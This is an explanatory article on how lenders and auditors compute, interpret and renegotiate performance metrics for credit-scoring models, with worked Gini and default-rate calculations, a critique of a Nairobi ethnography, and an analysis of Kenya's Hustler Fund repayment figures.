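# How performance metrics are renegotiated after an AI system is deployed, and how audits can detect it

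## What does a performance figure for a deployed model depend on?

A performance metric is a figure people use to judge a model, together with the rules for computing it. Examples include the error rate of a medical screening system and the share of a bank's borrowers who fail to repay. Once the system is in use, people can change what the metric counts, change the passing threshold, or agree to interpret the same number differently. They are renegotiating the metric when they do this with a stake in the result. To detect this, an auditor has to know what can change in how a figure is computed, judged and interpreted.

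Credit scoring illustrates those parts well because lenders have relied on statistical scores for decades and the arithmetic is simple enough to check by hand.

### From a score to a loan

A credit score ranks people by risk. The model takes what a lender knows about an applicant, such as past repayment and current debts, and turns it into a number. On most scales a higher number means a safer borrower. To build the model, a developer collects old accounts, sorts them into good and bad, and looks for characteristics that separate the two groups. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a manual chapter for US bank examiners whose text dates from 2007, describes the process in detail. (The FDIC, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, insures deposits and supervises banks.)

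The score has no effect until the lender picks a cut-off below which it refuses credit. A lower cut-off brings in more borrowers and more revenue, but also more people who will not pay. Management has to balance the approval rate against the loss rate, and two banks with the same model can reasonably choose different cut-offs. Some banks set separate cut-offs for separate populations, and some have a person review applications that score within a set band.

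Staff can also override the model by lending to someone who scored too low or refusing someone who scored high enough. The FDIC tells examiners that a high volume of overrides amounts to having no cut-off. So many overrides also make the measurement unreliable, because the loans made are no longer the ones the model selected.

### The choices inside one number

Suppose a lender says its model works well because the default rate, the share of loans that are not repaid, is only 8%. That claim depends on several decisions, and the lender could revise any of them without changing the model.

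The figure depends on the outcome definition, which here means what counts as a default. For borrowers with good credit histories, banks normally count an account as bad once it is 90 days late or has been written off. But the definition differs among banks, according to the FDIC, and a bank may use one definition for scoring and another for writing off debts. The figure also depends on how long each loan is observed. FICO scores, the best-known US credit scores, rank people by the likelihood of serious delinquency in the 24 months after scoring. A lender that switches from 90 days late to 180, or that watches each loan for 12 months instead of 24, will report fewer defaults on the same loans.

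The rate also depends on the denominator, the set of cases over which the lender computes it. The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors that writes international standards, uses a strict version in its *Studies on the Validation of Internal Rating Systems* (2005), dividing defaults during a year by the number of borrowers in the group at the start of that year. Lenders can also divide by all loans made or by loans outstanding. If a lender has made 1,000 loans of equal size, 900 have been repaid, and 60 of the 100 still open are overdue, the overdue share is 6% of all loans made and 60% of loans outstanding. Both figures are correct. Growth also changes the rate. A lender that doubles its number of open loans this month halves the share that is 90 days late, because no new loan is old enough to be 90 days late.

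"Threshold" has two meanings here. One is the cut-off at which the system acts. If a lender raises its cut-off, its default rate falls because it rejects more risky applicants, even though the model hasn't improved. The FDIC lists adjusting the cut-off to maintain a target loss rate as one of the most common responses to a weakening model, and often the easiest. The default rate can therefore stay steady while the model gets worse, as long as the lender keeps approving fewer people. Even a constant cut-off can mislead, because banks sometimes rescale their scores so that the same cut-off number keeps representing the same level of risk.

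The other threshold is the pass mark, the metric value at which management or a regulator calls the model good enough. It has no natural value. The Basel Committee concluded that nobody can meaningfully define a general minimum even for the two measures of ranking ability with the best statistical properties.

The lender also chose to report a default rate rather than a measure of how well the model ranks people by risk. *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) names the Gini coefficient and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic as the two most popular ranking measures for scorecards. A ranking measure can improve in a year when the default rate gets worse, so a lender with both figures can usually choose a favorable one to report.

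The last factor is the verdict, meaning what people take the number to show. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi, 2026), an ethnography of credit scoring in Nairobi, quotes a bank data scientist who expected a Gini of 0.6 from a good model of existing customers but only 0.3 from a decent model of new applicants. By that standard, whether a Gini of 0.45 is a disappointment or a success depends on which category the lender puts the model in.

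### Renegotiation, gaming and drift

Renegotiation is a change made after deployment, by people with a stake in the result, to what a metric counts, where its pass mark lies or what it is taken to show. A developer who picks "90 days late" before launch is designing a metric, not renegotiating it. A bank that retrains its model hasn't changed the metric. Moving the lending cut-off is an operating decision, because it changes who gets a loan but not how the default rate is computed. It becomes renegotiation when someone presents the lower default rate as proof of a better model, because that changes what the figure is taken to show.

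People can renegotiate a metric in good faith. Those who work with an outcome definition every day are often the first to notice that it is a poor one. But there is also an incentive to change it in bad faith. The FDIC warns examiners that people can inappropriately alter a model to dodge risk limits or disguise losses, and changing the metric can achieve the same with less work.

Two other things move performance figures after deployment, and people easily confuse them with renegotiation.

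Gaming occurs when the people being scored change their behaviour to get a better score. If customers learn that a busy account earns a higher credit limit, some will move money in and out of the account to make it look busy. A data scientist at a Kenyan bank described this problem to Mwesigwa and colleagues. Once customers do this, the score predicts repayment less well than it did when the bank built the model, even though the bank has changed nothing.

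Drift is a change in the world, such as a recession or the lender's entry into a new market, that weakens the old relationship between characteristics and repayment. *Credit Scores* (2024), a study of US credit bureau data, tracked the Gini of a conventional credit score each quarter. It stayed above 0.7 until early 2011, dropped to about 0.69 in the aftermath of the Great Recession, and then slowly recovered to 0.72. That is a small change for such a large shock, which is a reason for caution when a lender blames the economy for a collapse in its figures.

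Gaming and drift change the figure under fixed rules, whereas renegotiation can change the figure, or the verdict on it, even when the loans are the same. In practice they tend to occur together, because drift makes the figure look bad, which prompts someone to suggest that the old definition no longer fits.

### AUC and the Gini coefficient

The Gini coefficient comes up constantly in credit scoring, and people often read more into it than it contains.

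A related quantity, the AUC, is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer. A model that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

For example, say two defaulters had scores of 400 and 550, and three repayers had scores of 500, 600 and 700. That makes six pairs of one defaulter and one repayer. The defaulter has the lower score in every pair except one, where the defaulter scored 550 and the repayer 500. So the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

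(The letters stand for "area under the curve". For every possible cut-off, plot the share of defaulters who fall below it against the share of repayers who fall below it. The Basel Committee gives the short proof that the area under the resulting curve equals the probability just described.)

The Gini coefficient is the same information on a different scale:

Gini = 2 × AUC − 1

Random guessing now scores 0 and a perfect ranking still scores 1. The five borrowers above give a Gini of about 0.67. Tasche's *Validation of internal rating systems and PD estimates* (2006) equivalently describes the Gini as the chance of ranking a pair correctly minus the chance of ranking it the wrong way round. At a Gini of 0.80, the model ranks 90 pairs in 100 correctly and 10 incorrectly. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026) notes that the Gini can go as low as −1. A negative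 value means the model ranks more pairs incorrectly than correctly.

The Gini is computed from pairs of one defaulter and one repayer, so it does not depend on how common defaulters are. A model can have the same Gini in a population where 2% default and in one where 40% do. Only the order of the scores matters, so adding 100 points to every score or halving every predicted probability of default also leaves the Gini unchanged.

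Lenders use the term calibration for how well predicted probabilities match actual outcomes, which is separate from how well a model ranks borrowers. In an FDIC example, a credit bureau's chart shows that 1 in 20 borrowers at a certain score will go bad, but the bank finds that 5 in 20 do. The bank will lose far more than it planned for, even if the ranking is sound.

### One Gini, many default rates

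How much does a Gini of 0.80 tell a lender about its losses? The following calculation answers that for one simple case.

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants. If it approved all of them, 300 would default and 700 would repay. Assume that the scores in each group follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same spread, and that scores are scaled so that this spread, the standard deviation, is 1. The average defaulter scores 0, and the average repayer has a higher score, d.

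The first step is to find d. A Gini of 0.80 means an AUC of 0.90, so a random repayer outscores a random defaulter 90% of the time. The difference between two such scores is itself normal, with mean d and standard deviation √2, because the variances add. Write Φ(x) for the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x. Then:

AUC = Φ(d/√2) = 0.90

Φ reaches 0.90 at 1.2816, so d = 1.2816 × √2 ≈ 1.81. The two averages are about 1.81 standard deviations apart.

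Now choose a cut-off c and approve everyone who scores above it. A share 1 − Φ(c) of the defaulters gets through, and a share 1 − Φ(c − 1.81) of the repayers:

approved = 300 × [1 − Φ(c)] + 700 × [1 − Φ(c − 1.81)]

The default rate is the first term divided by the total. One can find the c that approves a given share of applicants by trying values until the total matches that share.

- To approve the safest 500, c has to be about 1.354. That lets in 8.8% of the defaulters (26 people) and 67.7% of the repayers (474 people). The default rate is 26/500, or about 5%.
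- To approve 800, c drops to about 0.141. Now 44.4% of the defaulters get in (133 people), along with 95.3% of the repayers (667 people). The default rate is 133/800, or about 17%.
- With no cut-off, all 300 defaulters get in, and the default rate is 30%.

The model is the same throughout, with a Gini of 0.80. The default rate goes from 5% to 30% only because the lender changes how many people it approves.

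Repeating the calculation for weaker models gives the following default rates among approved borrowers:

| Gini | Safest 20% approved | Safest 50% approved | Safest 80% approved | Everyone approved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 1.3% | 5.3% | 16.6% | 30% |
| 0.60 | 5.4% | 11.7% | 20.7% | 30% |
| 0.30 | 15.9% | 21.0% | 25.7% | 30% |

A better model lowers the default rate at any given approval rate below 100%. But a lender that approves a fifth of applicants using a model with a Gini of 0.60 has about the same default rate as one that approves half using a model with a Gini of 0.80. An outsider who sees only "5% defaults" cannot tell the two lenders apart.

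The default rate among approved borrowers depends on the mix of applicants as well as the approval rate. Suppose a lender approves the safest half of 1,000 applicants using a model with a Gini of 0.80. If 100 of the 1,000 would default, the default rate among approved borrowers is 0.9%, but if 500 would default, it is 18%.

The equal spread of the two curves was also an assumption. Tasche shows that it guarantees that risk falls steadily as the score rises, which makes a single cut-off the best possible rule. Real scores may not have equal spreads. If the defaulters' scores spread 1.5 times as widely as the repayers', a Gini of 0.80 and a 50% approval rate give 6.4% defaults. If the repayers' scores spread 1.5 times as widely as the defaulters', the figure is 3.5%. In *The shape of an ROC curve in the evaluation of credit scoring* (2024), Kochański made this point with two hypothetical scorecards.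 Both have a Gini of 0.7, but their ROC curves have different shapes, and Kochański compares how far each would lower a bad rate of 8% once the lender applies a cut-off. In *Two Numbers Are Better Than One* (2025), Kochański therefore argues for reporting a second figure beside the usual one, and suggests a parameter for the shape of the curve.

So the Gini measures ranking and does not fix a default rate. Mwesigwa and colleagues write that a Gini of 0.80 to 0.85 should typically produce defaults of 3–6%, and they infer from much higher reported defaults that the real Gini was probably lower. It may have been, but that inference also requires the approval rate and the mix of applicants. In the example above, defaults of 3–6% correspond to approving between about 37% and 53% of applicants. A lender that approves four in five will see 17% defaults, even if the model ranks exactly as well as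 its developers promised.

### Why a Gini falls in use

Lenders often find that a model's Gini is lower in use than it was in development. The most familiar reason is that the new applicants differ from the people in the development sample. A model learns which characteristics went with default in one population at one time, and Tasche warns that it may rank borrowers hardly better than chance in a very different portfolio. The original figure may also have been too high, because a model can fit chance patterns in its development data. The Basel Committee therefore wants ranking ability tested on an independent dataset as well.

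A less obvious reason is that lenders only learn what happens to the people they approve. In the earlier example, the lender approved the safest 500 of 1,000 applicants. The Gini is 0.80 across all the applicants but about 0.49 across the approved half, because the cut-off removed the applicants who were easy to rank and left a group of fairly similar people. So a vendor who quotes 0.80 and a lender who measures 0.49 can both be right about the same model on the same day, because their figures cover different groups. Developers have a similar problem when they build a model from past loans, so they try to estimate how rejected applicants would have behaved. Lenders call this reject inference, and it rests on assumptions that nobody can check without lending to those people.

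Some of the movement in a Gini is noise, and the amount depends mainly on the number of defaulters in the sample. For a model with an AUC of 0.75, the Basel Committee calculates that a sample with 100 defaulters can leave a 95% confidence interval for the AUC up to 0.17 wide. The interval for the Gini is twice as wide, at 0.34, so a measured Gini of 0.50 could reflect a true value anywhere from about 0.33 to 0.67. A small lender's rise from 0.45 to 0.50 is therefore probably noise. With 5,000 defaulters, the Gini interval shrinks to about 0.05.

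Pooling can have the opposite effect and make a model look better than it is. Suppose a lender has 500 new borrowers, of whom 150 default, and 500 repeat borrowers, of whom 25 default. Within each group the model is weak, with an AUC of 0.65 (a Gini of 0.30). But it scores every repeat borrower above every new one, which is easy because the lender knows who has borrowed before.

A single Gini for all 1,000 people compares each of the 175 defaulters with each of the 825 repayers, which makes 144,375 pairs. In 64,375 of these, both people come from the same group, and the model ranks 65% of them correctly. It also correctly ranks all 71,250 pairs of a new defaulter and a repeat repayer, but none of the 8,750 pairs of a repeat defaulter and a new repayer. Overall, it ranks about 78% of the pairs correctly, which gives a Gini of 0.57.

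The pooled figure is nearly double the figure for either group, even though the lender is no better at judging new borrowers than before. Pooling also improves the default rate, which is 17.5% for the pool and 30% among new borrowers.

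## What did the researchers in Nairobi observe?

Mwesigwa and colleagues studied how people in Nairobi build credit scores and decide whether they work. Lending by phone is well established in Kenya. In 2012 Safaricom, the dominant telecoms company, and a bank launched a loan product that scored people partly on their calls and airtime purchases. App-based lenders followed from 2014. Many of their customers have no formal credit history, so a lender has little past data to check a model against before using it.

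### The fieldwork

Mwesigwa, who is from Uganda and had followed Nairobi's technology companies as a journalist for over a decade, did the fieldwork while living in the city from February to November 2025. It centred on four startups, which the researchers gave pseudonyms. The largest, Moonshot, had 10 to 20 staff, sold scoring products to lenders and ran an app that connected borrowers with them. The other three had fewer than 10 staff each. One sold scoring and loan-management software to savings cooperatives and similar lenders, one worked on computing scores on the borrower's own phone, and one was building data systems for lenders.

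The startup teams mostly worked remotely, so Mwesigwa could watch them only when they came to the city, about every other month. He sat in on some work sprints and company events, and visited banks that the startups were courting. People were often guarded about their work, citing non-disclosure agreements and company secrets, and some tried to find out what he had learned about their competitors.

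He also conducted 32 interviews, about 38 hours in all, with 30 people. Thirteen worked in AI and data, and eight in financial services, including at banks and telecoms companies. The rest worked in consulting, policy, development or investment. He went to 11 technology events. One startup gave him an anonymized Kenyan credit-scoring dataset with more than 80,000 rows, but the published findings include no Gini or default rate computed from it.

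Mwesigwa narrates three scenes from his field notes: a workshop on data sharing, a product launch and a live audio discussion on X with a government official. In all three, organizations were presenting themselves to an audience. His account of how staff judged whether a model's results were good enough comes almost entirely from interviews, and much of it is recollection. He does not describe a meeting at which staff looked at results and argued about them.

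### Guesswork at the start

A new lender has no past loans from which to build a model. A consultant who had worked for a large bank in the early days of Kenyan credit scoring said that banks relied instead on experienced credit officers and risk analysts, who listed the characteristics they associated with repayment and gave each one points. The consultant called the result "guesswork, but expert guesswork". The startups began with versions of the same method. Once enough loans had ended, data scientists could replace the guessed points with weights fitted to actual repayments.

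The startups had plenty of raw data about people, though not about loans. M-Pesa, Safaricom's mobile money service, texts customers after every transaction, so an app with permission to read messages can reconstruct much of a person's income and spending. But someone still has to interpret the entries, and one Moonshot interviewee described spending four hours reading transactions by hand to see how people earned, spent, saved and bet.

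The same interviewee described Moonshot's failed first model, which used the total money that had flowed through a person's account in six months, and perhaps a measure of how much the outflows varied. The team assumed that somebody who moved 1.5 million shillings would certainly repay a loan of 500 (about US$4), but the repayment rate was about 20%. The interviewee said this was because people with a lot of cash flow had loans from five or six lenders at once, did not mind small penalties, and repaid when they felt like it.

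The interviewee gave this figure from memory and hedged it ("something like 20%"). The failure is believable, because people who sell credit scores have little reason to invent a story in which four in five loans went bad. The precise rate is harder to interpret, because the interviewee didn't say how the outcome was defined. If some customers repaid when they felt like it, some of the missing 80% were only late, and the figure depends on when it was measured.

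Moonshot responded by changing its lending rules. It stopped sorting applicants into people who would default and people who would not, and instead gave riskier borrowers smaller credit limits, which it raised if they behaved well. This is a reasonable way to limit losses, but it also changes later performance figures. Suppose a lender has 100 safer borrowers, of whom 5 default, and 100 riskier ones, of whom 20 default. If everyone borrows 20,000 shillings and defaulters repay nothing, 12.5% of borrowers default and the lender loses 12.5% of its money. If the lender cuts the riskier group's limit to 5,000 and the same people default, the default rate is still 12.5%, but the lender loses only 8% of its money. An outsider who saw the 8% figure might conclude that the model had learned to pick better customers.

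### A score that was "80% better"

Mwesigwa attended the launch of Moonshot's new score, an invitation-only evening for banks, telecoms companies and other lenders. The chief technology officer told the guests that the score combined credit bureau records with phone data and that Moonshot had trained it on more than 10 million transactions. The officer also said the score was 80% better than three industry-standard scores at separating good borrowers from bad ones, but did not name the three.

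It is unclear what "80% better" meant. A rival score with a Gini of 0.40 ranks 70 pairs in 100 correctly. If the new score's Gini was 80% higher, it was 0.72, and the new score ranks 86 pairs in 100 correctly. If the new score made 80% fewer ranking mistakes, it ranks 94 correctly and has a Gini of 0.88. It cannot have ranked 80% more pairs correctly, because that would be 126 in 100. An 80% higher Gini is also impossible if the rival's Gini was above 0.56, because the maximum is 1. Mwesigwa's field note also describes the claimed margin as "orders of magnitude", but 80% is not an order of magnitude on any ordinary reading.

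Mwesigwa was in the room, so there is good evidence that Moonshot made the claim. The claim matters because it set an expectation in a form that a buyer would find hard to check later. It is not a renegotiation, though, because the score was only just going on sale.

### What people expected of a Gini

Interviewees in data science and product jobs repeatedly cited the Gini coefficient as the measure of a model. Only the bank data scientist gave explicit pass marks, citing norms of 0.6 for behavioural models (of existing customers) and 0.3 for application models (of new ones). The data scientist said the lower figure was justified because data on new applicants "is scanty". That is a reason to expect a weaker model, but it doesn't show that a lender can make money with one.

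Neither number is unusual in the banking literature. The Basel Committee reported in 2005 that in practice the Gini tended to fall between 0.5 and 0.8, but warned that this depended heavily on the portfolio and the number of defaulters. *Validation of internal rating systems and PD estimates* gives an example of a "life-like" score with a Gini of 0.336. Both pass marks are working conventions that a lender could later relax, but nobody in the Nairobi study describes a lender changing either one.

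Frequent model updates make any pass mark harder to apply. The same bank had at least 25 models and updated its behavioural ones every month. A loan takes at least three months to become 90 days overdue, so by the time the bank learns of such a default, it has updated the model behind the loan about three times. Staff can then truthfully say that the model that produced the bad loans is no longer in use. Moonshot had at least 15 models and updated them less regularly. One interviewee there said the company put more weight on getting its basic assumptions about borrowers' psychology right.

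A product lead who had worked for a telecoms company and had over two decades in banking reported repeatedly seeing scorecards with a Gini of 0.80 to 0.85, and then seeing 15% to 30% of the resulting loans default. Asked whether that was to be expected, the product lead said, "Probably no."

Mwesigwa and colleagues agree. Their rule is that such a Gini should produce defaults of 3–6%, and they infer from it that the real Gini was probably between a negative value and 0.25 (they also give the upper limit as 0.2). This does not follow, because a Gini does not determine the default rate.

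A published example contradicts the inference. In *The Gini–Bayes Connection*, Burakov (2026) works through a portfolio of 115 borrowers, 20 of whom default. The default rate is 17%, well inside the range that the product lead described, and the Gini is 0.44, about twice the ceiling that Mwesigwa and colleagues infer. Adding four copies of every repayer, but no defaulters, would give 495 borrowers and a default rate of 4%. The Gini would still be 0.44, because the numbers of correctly ranked pairs, wrongly ranked pairs and ties would each increase fivefold.

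The product lead's scorecards may have worked as advertised on a risky population, or they may have ranked people much less accurately in use than in development, which is common. Distinguishing the two would require the Gini on the loans actually made, which the product lead did not supply.

I think the more useful finding here is about expectations.

An experienced product lead expected a high Gini to mean low defaults. Colleagues on the business side of other banks voiced the same frustration, so they apparently expected this too. A vendor who quotes a Gini of 0.85 to people who believe this has in effect promised them low losses without stating a default rate. If losses are then high, the bank and the vendor can argue over who is to blame, with no agreed figure for settling the dispute.

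Interviewees mostly blamed the data. The product lead and a colleague in banking both suspected that credit bureau records and banks' internal records were inadequate. But the product lead also said that Safaricom, which has far more data, had the same trouble with new applicants, which suggests that more data might not fix the problem. A platform manager at a telecoms company said that phone companies reassign disused numbers, so a single number may have had six or seven owners. Lenders that identify borrowers by phone number can therefore attribute one person's default to another. Such errors would corrupt the default records that lenders use to train and evaluate the model.

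### Good customers and bad customers

The product lead also believed that 20% to 30% of new mass-market borrowers in Kenya will default whatever the lender does. Those who repay tend to keep repaying and become repeat customers. On this view, the scorecard's purpose is to bring defaults down from 20% to perhaps 15% or 10%, and the lender has to "use the good customers to take care of the bad customers". The product lead said some large lenders could lend to their established customers without a scorecard.

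A lender can reach that target without improving its scoring, because making loans shows it which customers repay, and it can lend to them again. Suppose it lends to 1,000 new people and 200 default. The 800 who repaid borrow again, and 5% of them (40 people) default. The 760 who repaid twice borrow a third time, and 38 default. The default rate across all loans made so far is 20% after the first round, 13% after the second and 11% after the third.

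Mwesigwa and colleagues interpret the practice as a way to "boost the overall performance metrics" of loan products. The product lead's words could also simply mean that profits from reliable customers cover losses on the others, as in most lending. The practice would become renegotiation if somebody presented the 11% as evidence about the scorecard, but the interview does not show anyone doing so.

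Interviewees also gave different figures for the starting point. The telecoms platform manager put the normal repayment rate for mobile loans at around 60%, which implies that about 40% go unpaid. The product lead put the unpaid rate for new borrowers at 20% to 30%, and it should be lower still with repeat customers included. They may have had different lenders in mind, or counted a loan as unpaid after different delays. Neither defined an unpaid loan or specified the denominator, so it is impossible to tell whether they disagreed about the facts.

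### When people set the score aside

Several interviewees gave credit scores little weight. An analyst at an investment fund found credit bureau reports "OK" but said they did not show why an investment was a bad idea, so the fund put much more work into getting to know the entrepreneur. Another interviewee, who had built risk models abroad, said credit scores "literally mean nothing". This person argued that people in Kenya regard having no formal debt as a good thing, so an empty credit file does not indicate a bad borrower.

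The telecoms platform manager described savings cooperatives overriding credit bureau listings outright. Borrowers listed as defaulters would approach a director or loan officer they knew at a cooperative, often one connected with a church, and get a loan anyway. The manager blamed these relationships for a large part of the country's unpaid loans.

An investment fund that interviews an entrepreneur is appropriately using a credit report as one input among several, while a cooperative that lends to a friend of the director against the bureau's record is overriding it. The person who described the cooperatives worked for a telecoms company, so this is an outsider's account. Mwesigwa and colleagues don't report how many overrides there were or compare how the overridden loans performed. They also note an important exception for digital lenders, which make so many small loans that automated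 systems decide, with little room for personal discretion.

Even there, the loan depends on other rules as well as the model. A data scientist at a large bank said that the final score was 85% credit bureau score and 15% the bank's own, and that the bank then checked what the customer could afford. A customer who could afford 1,500 shillings might get 1,000. The default rate on those loans reflects the whole process, so it is weak evidence about the bank's own model. The model's developers can blame the bureau score or the affordability rule if the loans go bad, and still take some of the credit if they do well.

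### Alignment

Mwesigwa and colleagues explain all this as alignment, the technical and persuasive work that lets people at different levels of an enterprise cooperate on a shared problem. The idea comes from Joan Fujimura, a sociologist who studied cancer research in the 1980s and asked what makes a scientific problem "doable".

Fujimura's answer, as Fahimi, Russo and colleagues (2024) explain in *Articulation Work and Tinkering for Fairness in Machine Learning*, is that a problem is doable when the experiment, the laboratory and the wider social world fit together. Their example is a PhD student who wants to test a tool for explaining a model's outputs on real users. The student has to design the study and recruit participants, get support from a supervisor, and belong to a research community that accepts user studies as evidence. If any of these fails, so does the project. The planning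 and coordinating that hold them together are called articulation work, and running the study is called production work. When something goes wrong, the student improvises, perhaps by changing the timetable or sending a busy supervisor video updates. Fahimi and colleagues call this tinkering.

A credit score needs the same kind of fit. A data scientist can raise the Gini on a test dataset, but the product team also has to want the score, lenders have to buy it, the law has to permit the data collection, and enough borrowers have to repay.

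Mwesigwa and colleagues add that the adjustment runs in both directions, which they call two-way translation. People make the model acceptable to the world, for instance by running user surveys, complying with the data protection law and launching the score as a triumph of financial inclusion. They also make the world more suitable for the model. Moonshot, for example, tracked whether several people were borrowing through the same phone, which can be a sign of fraud. But sharing a phone is common in rural Kenya and among poorer people in cities, and a borrower who learns that sharing counts against them has a reason to stop. Lenders also use the threat of a bad credit bureau listing to push people into repayment habits that earn a good score.

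There is less evidence for the second direction. Mwesigwa did not interview borrowers, so the claim that they changed their behaviour is based mainly on what lenders said about them and on earlier research.

In AI safety, alignment usually means getting an AI system to pursue the goals that people intend it to pursue. Mwesigwa and colleagues regard this as a one-directional effort to make models safe for the world, concerned with what models ought to do, whereas their own concept describes how people coordinate. An AI system that pursues the wrong goal is misaligned in the safety sense even if everyone is content with it. Alignment in the Nairobi sense is not evidence that a model works, because a lender, its investors and its regulator could be well aligned around a model that barely ranks borrowers at all, provided they had all come to accept its results.

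The concept helps explain why a metric might move. A lender with a disappointing default rate can improve the model, press borrowers harder, or decide that the rate is normal for the market, and the last is often the cheapest option. The concept's weakness is its breadth. Mwesigwa and colleagues count the launch of a score, the blacklisting of borrowers and the excuses for a bad result all as alignment, and it is not obvious what finding in Nairobi would have counted against the theory.

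### Did anyone change a metric?

Mwesigwa and colleagues conclude that people managed the gap between claimed and actual performance through justification, blame and discretion. The interviews support that, but they give much less support to the stronger claim that lenders rewrote their metrics. Nobody in the study describes a lender switching its measure from 30 days overdue to 90, removing a group of loans from the denominator or lowering the Gini a model had to reach.

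The best evidence concerns how people interpreted a figure. The product lead treated a default rate of 10% as about the lowest anyone could achieve in Kenya, and a bank where everyone believed that would call 10% a success. Establishing renegotiation would require knowing what the same people expected before the results came in, but the interviews took place afterwards. The product lead may have lowered the bar after years of disappointment or may have held the same view from the start.

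The study also cannot show how common any of this is, because Mwesigwa reached people through contacts and events in one city and the startups he followed were small. The Hustler Fund, a government loan scheme, does offer a case with published figures and a public defence of them. When people complained about its defaults, its promoters answered that it was a policy intervention and not a business.

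## How can one loan fund be 15% unpaid and 64% overdue?

The Hustler Fund, officially the Financial Inclusion Fund, is a Kenyan state lender that President William Ruto launched on 30 November 2022 to keep a campaign promise. It lends by mobile phone. New customers start with a loan of 500 shillings for 14 days and can borrow more if they repay.

In March 2026 the Fund's chief executive, Henry Tanui, told a parliamentary committee that only 15% of the money lent was still unpaid, as Thiong'o reported in *MPs demand names of defaulters as Hustler Fund unpaid loans hit Sh12.5b* (2026). But Eastleigh Voice's *Hustler, Uwezo, and other funds struggle with billions in unpaid loans* cites an audit that found 64% of the money owed to the Fund in June 2024 had been outstanding for more than a year.

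Both figures can be right. Tanui divided the unpaid money by all the money the Fund had ever lent, including money that customers had borrowed, repaid and borrowed again. The auditor divided the overdue debt by the money still owed.

### How the Fund chose its borrowers

The best account of the Fund's scoring comes from the telecoms platform manager whom Mwesigwa and colleagues interviewed. The manager said the Fund's designers objected that existing credit scores excluded most of the population. Some people qualified for only 100 shillings. So the new scoring "put to the side" betting and account turnover, both of which lenders normally consider. The president also announced that the Fund would not report defaulters to the credit bureaus.

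The manager put the Fund's repayment rate at "well below 40%", compared with about 60% for mobile loans generally. Mwesigwa and colleagues attribute the low rate partly to the missing betting data and the lack of bureau listings. The lack of bureau listings is the more convincing explanation, because nobody compared the Fund's score with a version that included betting and turnover, and Moonshot's first model relied on turnover and failed.

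Borrowers also had little to fear from defaulting. *Failing the Hustlers* (2025), a Kenya Human Rights Commission report that calls for the Fund's abolition, describes the penalties. Interest rises from 8% to 9.5% a year on day 15, but even at the higher rate, a year's interest on a 500-shilling loan is less than 50 shillings. After 30 days the Fund freezes the account, but a borrower can get around that by switching phone companies. The Commission also describes a growing public belief that the loans were a reward for votes and didn't have to be repaid.

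### A hundred borrowers

Suppose 100 people each borrow 500 shillings. Sixty never repay. The other 40 repay and borrow the same amount again until each has repaid ten loans. The lender has now lent 30,000 shillings to the sixty and 200,000 to the forty.

- 60% of borrowers defaulted (60 of 100).
- 13% of the money lent is lost (30,000 of 230,000).
- 100% of the remaining balance is overdue, because only the sixty still owe anything.
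- 60% of the original capital is gone (30,000 of 50,000).

The share of lending lost fell from 60% after the first round to 43% after the second and 23% after the fifth, even though none of the sixty had paid anything back. If the forty had borrowed 1,000 shillings in each round after the first, the share lost after the fifth would have been 7%.

The 100% is an example of portfolio at risk, the share of the outstanding balance that is overdue by more than a stated number of days. It depends on when the lender measures it. If the forty had all borrowed again that morning, they would owe 20,000 shillings that wasn't due yet, and the portfolio at risk would be 60%.

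Portfolio at risk can also make a good short-term lender look bad. Repaid 14-day loans leave the balance within two weeks, while bad loans stay on it until the lender collects them or writes them off. Suppose a lender lends 100 shillings every fortnight, loses 1% of it, and never writes anything off. After a year it has 26 shillings of bad debt and 100 shillings of new loans, so its portfolio at risk is 21%. After five years it is 57%. So the audit's 64% doesn't mean that 64% of the Fund's loans went bad.

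### The published figures

Officials and critics have used many different figures for the real Fund. The table also draws on the Office of the Auditor-General's *Report of the Auditor-General on Financial Inclusion Fund (Hustler Fund)* (2026), which contains the audit and the Fund's annual report for the year to June 2025. *Why Sh12.6 billion under Hustler Fund may have been lost* (Thiong'o, 2025) reports Tanui's statement to MPs, also used in the table, that only KSh 1.4 billion of the KSh 14 billion the Treasury had provided was still revolving.

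| Figure | Date | Source | What counts as bad | Denominator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 68.3% | December 2022 | Kenya Human Rights Commission | Not repaid | Not stated |
| 34% | June 2023 | Audit, quoted by the Kenya Human Rights Commission | Any unpaid money | All money lent since launch |
| 78% | June 2023 | Same audit | More than 90 days overdue | Principal still owed |
| 64% | June 2024 | Audit, quoted by Eastleigh Voice | Outstanding for over a year | All loan receivables |
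| Under 15% | 2024/25 | The Fund's annual report | "PAR" (portfolio at risk), number of days not stated | Not stated |
| 87% | June 2025 | Office of the Auditor-General | Outstanding for over a year | All receivables |
| 90% | November 2025 | Tanui, reported by Thiong'o | No longer revolving | Money from the Treasury |
| 15% | March 2026 | Tanui, reported by Thiong'o | Any unpaid money | All money lent since launch |

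Both figures for June 2023 come from the same audit, so different dates or data can't explain the gap between them. The Fund had lent KSh 32.0 billion, of which KSh 10.95 billion was unpaid. The Commission gives this share as 32.4%, but the amounts it quotes work out to 34.2%. Most of the unpaid money was more than 90 days late.

An undated page from Kenya's parliament, *Special Funds Accounts Committee Wants Details of Hustler Fund Defaulters*, gives the Fund's "default rate" as 78%. This is probably the June 2023 portfolio at risk under another name. The page also reports KSh 7 billion in unpaid loans and more than KSh 13 billion lent, which would be a default rate of about 54%. MPs at the meeting doubted that the reported default figures were authentic.

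### The Commission's 68.3%

The 68.3% that the Commission presents as the Fund's default rate is from December 2022, when the Fund was a few weeks old. Mwesigwa and colleagues cite the Commission for a rate above 68%. The summary of the Commission's report makes the figure look more recent by placing it next to KSh 9.6 billion of lending "by December 2023", but the body of the report dates that total to 19 December 2022.

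The Commission doesn't explain how it arrived at 68.3%, but it reports daily repayment rates of 32% to 59% for 14–20 December 2022, so the figure may be the share not repaid on the worst day. The fund had opened on 30 November and its loans ran for 14 days, so on 20 December nobody who had borrowed after 6 December was late.

The Commission then treats all the unpaid money as lost and, in what it calls a rough calculation, estimates the Fund's cost to taxpayers at 71.5%. It adds the government's borrowing cost of 8.2% and running costs of 3% to the 68.3%, then subtracts the 8% interest that borrowers pay. But the 68.3% is a share of loans that last two weeks, while the interest rates are annual, so the total isn't a meaningful cost.

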